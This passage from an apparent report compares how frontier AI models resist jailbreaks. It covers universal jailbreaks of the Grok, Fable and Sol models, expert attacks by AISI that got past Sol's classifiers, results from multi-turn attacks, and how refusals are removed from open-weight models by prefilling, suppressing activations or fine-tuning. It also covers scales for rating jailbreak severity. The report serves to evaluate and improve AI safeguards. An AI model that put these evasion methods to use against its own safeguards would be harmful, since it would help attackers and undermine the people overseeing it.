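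A comparison with the earlier Grok 4.3 suggests that a developer can make a model more resistant to jailbreaks in one domain without doing so in the others. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In each of the other domains, the number of universal jailbreaks was about the same or higher on Grok 4.5.

The zeros for Fable and Sol are strong evidence of better protection against common attacks, but they don't rule out failures. None of the 1,000 random combinations succeeded, which by the 3/n rule puts the share that work below about 0.3%. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so 300,000 of them could still be universal jailbreaks.

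Timm and colleagues also checked their automatic grading against 600 human judgements and found that it missed 23.6% of successful attacks. If those mistakes were spread evenly, a combination that really worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and wouldn't count as universal. The totals for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low.

Timm and colleagues assessed whether an answer was relevant and specific, but not whether it was accurate. They also ranked the models without measuring over-refusal. That omission matters because Fable had an unusually wide safety margin, and OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for Sol blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. These protections probably blocked some harmless requests too.

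FAR.AI emphasises that an attacker refused by one model can try another. Multiple safeguards within one system are useful because an attacker has to get past all of them, but this doesn't apply across companies, where the attacker needs to defeat only one company's system. Fable's strong protection does little to stop someone who can get equally useful help from Grok.

### Expert attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol

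Testers from the UK's AISI had much more success against Sol. OpenAI reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing before the model's release. AISI often developed these jailbreaks within hours, and some let the model complete long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The jailbreaks appeared to preserve the model's abilities on public tests of offensive cybersecurity.

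Unlike ordinary attackers, AISI's testers knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, could read the monitor's reasoning and saw in real time how the classifiers labelled each attempt. This kind of feedback can remove much of the benefit of having several layers. In an invented example, three layers each fail against one in 20 variations of a different part of an attack. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attack worked needs about 8,000 attempts on average (20 × 20 × 20). An attacker who can see which layers failed can solve each part separately in about 60 attempts (20 + 20 + 20), assuming the parts still work when combined.

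Ordinary users get a little information about which safeguard stopped a request. Anthropic tells Fable users when a classifier has blocked their request, so they can distinguish a block from a refusal by the model. These notices help people whose harmless requests trigger the classifier, but they also help attackers work out which safeguard to target.

The results from AISI and FAR.AI are compatible. FAR.AI used static attacks that didn't change in response to what Sol did, while AISI's testers could learn from every failure. FAR.AI also tested Sol after OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix the particular jailbreaks that AISI had reported before release. However, AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

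AISI had similar success with an earlier model, finding a universal jailbreak for the safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. FAR.AI's combinations also failed on that model. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that testers had jailbroken every frontier model they examined, although dedicated engineering had made this significantly harder. For leading systems, the practical difference between good and poor safeguards may therefore be how much skill and time an attack takes, as in the earlier distinction between proving that a jailbreak exists and finding one.

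### Single messages and persistent attackers

Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 closed models from five companies. Its report, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026), compares 2,006 single-message attacks on each model with a total of 6,986 attacks in which the attacker could adapt over several turns. The table gives attack success rates for nine of the models, with the single-message rates for the Nova models calculated from the published differences.

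| Model | Single message | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

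Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 had similar failure rates on single messages, but GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often over several turns. A customer who chose a model by its single-message score would miss this difference.

The three Amazon models did better over several turns, which is surprising if an adaptive attacker can always do at least as well as one who sends a single message. This is probably because the two tests used different requests and methods, so the gap between the columns doesn't measure the effect of conversation length or persistence alone.

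Turning on reasoning roughly halved Grok's failure rate in multi-turn conversations. Customers choose this setting themselves, and it made more difference than switching between many of the models. Conley and Chang recommend that developers disclose how such settings affect safety.

The requests varied widely in severity. Hate speech, profanity and specialised advice had the highest success rates among single-message attacks, and the conversations ranged from murder to advertising-style content. Cisco also deliberately chose difficult prompts. An 11% rate in this study is therefore not comparable with FAR.AI's 75% threshold for weapons and cyberattacks.

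Conley and Chang say their results measure base-model behaviour, without the system prompts and content filters a finished product might have. However, they reached the models through the developers' APIs, where a developer may apply some filters to all traffic. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang said that guardrails reduce the risk without eliminating it. Cisco benefits commercially if customers conclude that models need more protection, but the other evidence supports the same general point.

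### Tests that separate the layers

Most of these tests can't show whether a model resisted an attack because of its training or because of the controls around it. To measure what the controls add, a tester has to run the same attacks on the same model with and without the controls.

OpenAI tested the best universal jailbreak that its own automated search had found for Sol on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without one. With blocking switched on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks. After OpenAI improved the safeguards, the attack succeeded on none.

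The first two figures imply that Sol's trained refusals were stopping few, if any, of these tasks even before the jailbreak. The blocking therefore provided nearly all the protection in this test. The zero is less informative, because OpenAI had improved its safeguards using what it learned from this attack.

The near-equal scores also show that a jailbreak can work without making a capable model less useful. Some of the attacks on Claude Opus 4 did make it less useful, but developers evidently can't rely on that side effect for protection with newer models.

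| Test | Controls outside the model | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Off, then on | What the classifiers added against generated jailbreaks |
| OpenAI's CyberGym test of Sol | Off, then on | What blocking added against one jailbreak |
| OpenAI's standard jailbreak test of Sol | Without the full set | Mainly the model's own resistance |
| Conley and Chang | Not fully known | Mainly the model's own resistance |
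| Timm and colleagues | On | The whole system |
| AISI's tests of Sol | On | The whole system against well-informed experts |

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so running the same attacks on both would show how much protection Fable's additional safeguards provide. Anthropic's account of the June incident instead compares Fable with weaker models, which shows how much an attacker would gain from using Fable.

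Whole-system tests are still the most relevant to the public, because attackers face the whole system. But these tests can't show how much protection would remain if one layer failed. If Fable's result came almost entirely from its classifiers, a fault in the software that runs them could leave users with a model much like Mythos. The same fault would matter less if Fable's trained refusals were also strong.

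### Models that anyone can download

When a company hosts a model, it runs its classifiers, probes and account reviews on its own servers, so users can't switch them off. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. The developer can publish a safety classifier alongside the model, but can't make anyone use the classifier.

In the opening example, removing the classifier raises the share of harmful attempts that succeed from 0.1% to 5%. The share rises further if the user also attacks the safety training. Someone with the weights can supply the start of a harmful answer, suppress the activations that lead to a refusal or fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. Each method greatly weakened refusals in the open models described earlier. Hosted models usually give outsiders much less control over how an answer starts, the activations and fine-tuning.

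A developer also can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. Anthropic could put a new classifier in front of every Fable user, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish an improved version, and people who want harmful help have good reason to keep the old one.

FAR.AI's own methods show how usable a jailbroken open-weight model can be. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of their harmful requests and to answer them, so they could build grading criteria from the answers. They also used open-weight models to rate the technical requests, because closed models often refused.

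Open-weight models still differ in how well they resist attacks that use only prompts. In an earlier Cisco study of eight such models, described by Help Net Security, attacks over several turns succeeded two to ten times as often as single messages, and more than 90% of the time on Mistral Large-2. F5 Labs (2026), part of another company that sells security products, gave the open-weight GLM-5.2 a security score of 46.58, compared with 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5, although GLM-5.2 was nearly as capable as Claude Opus 4.8. However, F5 Labs also found that another open-weight model had reached a level of security that only closed models had achieved a few months earlier.

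Hosting a model lets a company add controls, but it doesn't make the model secure unless the company adds them and they work. Grok 4.3, a hosted model, scored only 16.25 on the same scale, well below GLM-5.2. But good resistance to prompts gives less protection to a downloadable model, because its users can change the weights as well as the prompts.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model is the protection most likely to still work after someone downloads it, as with the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. This is much harder to do for cybersecurity, the subject of the Fable dispute.

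### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

After that dispute, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks in July, with five levels from informational to critical. The initial rating is based on the sum of four scores, which measure how much a jailbreak improves on the attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. If the jailbreak offers no improvement over existing tools, it gets the lowest initial rating regardless of the other three factors. Reviewers can raise a rating that seems to understate the danger, but they can't lower one.

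The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as founding members, later released a similar draft for use across companies. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four components, each scored from 0 to 3:

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | Similar to the model without safeguards |
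| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyber operation |
| Ease of deployment | Needs continual guidance from an expert | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope make up the severity score, while the two measures of ease make up the likelihood score. The Forum combines the two scores into a rating from low to critical, and capability gain limits how far the other scores can move that rating. The draft is open for comments until 21 December, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

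Scoring the components separately would describe cases such as AISI's attacks on Sol more precisely than a single label such as "universal jailbreak". Those attacks seemed to preserve the model's abilities, which suggests a high score for capability gain. But the testers had privileged access, so ease of discovery would probably score 0.

The scale alone would not have settled the argument over Fable. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was right, the capability gain was zero and the jailbreak would get a low rating. Someone who believed the technique could reach further would rate it higher. The companies that helped found the Forum also have an interest in how it rates failures of their own products, so it matters who runs the comparison.

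Both drafts measure capability gain against the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then would have been severe, but the same result today would add nothing, because every scanner can detect the flaw. These tools also include other AI models. If an attacker can already get the same help from a model with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of a better protected model receives a lower rating, even though the resulting attack could do just as much damage.
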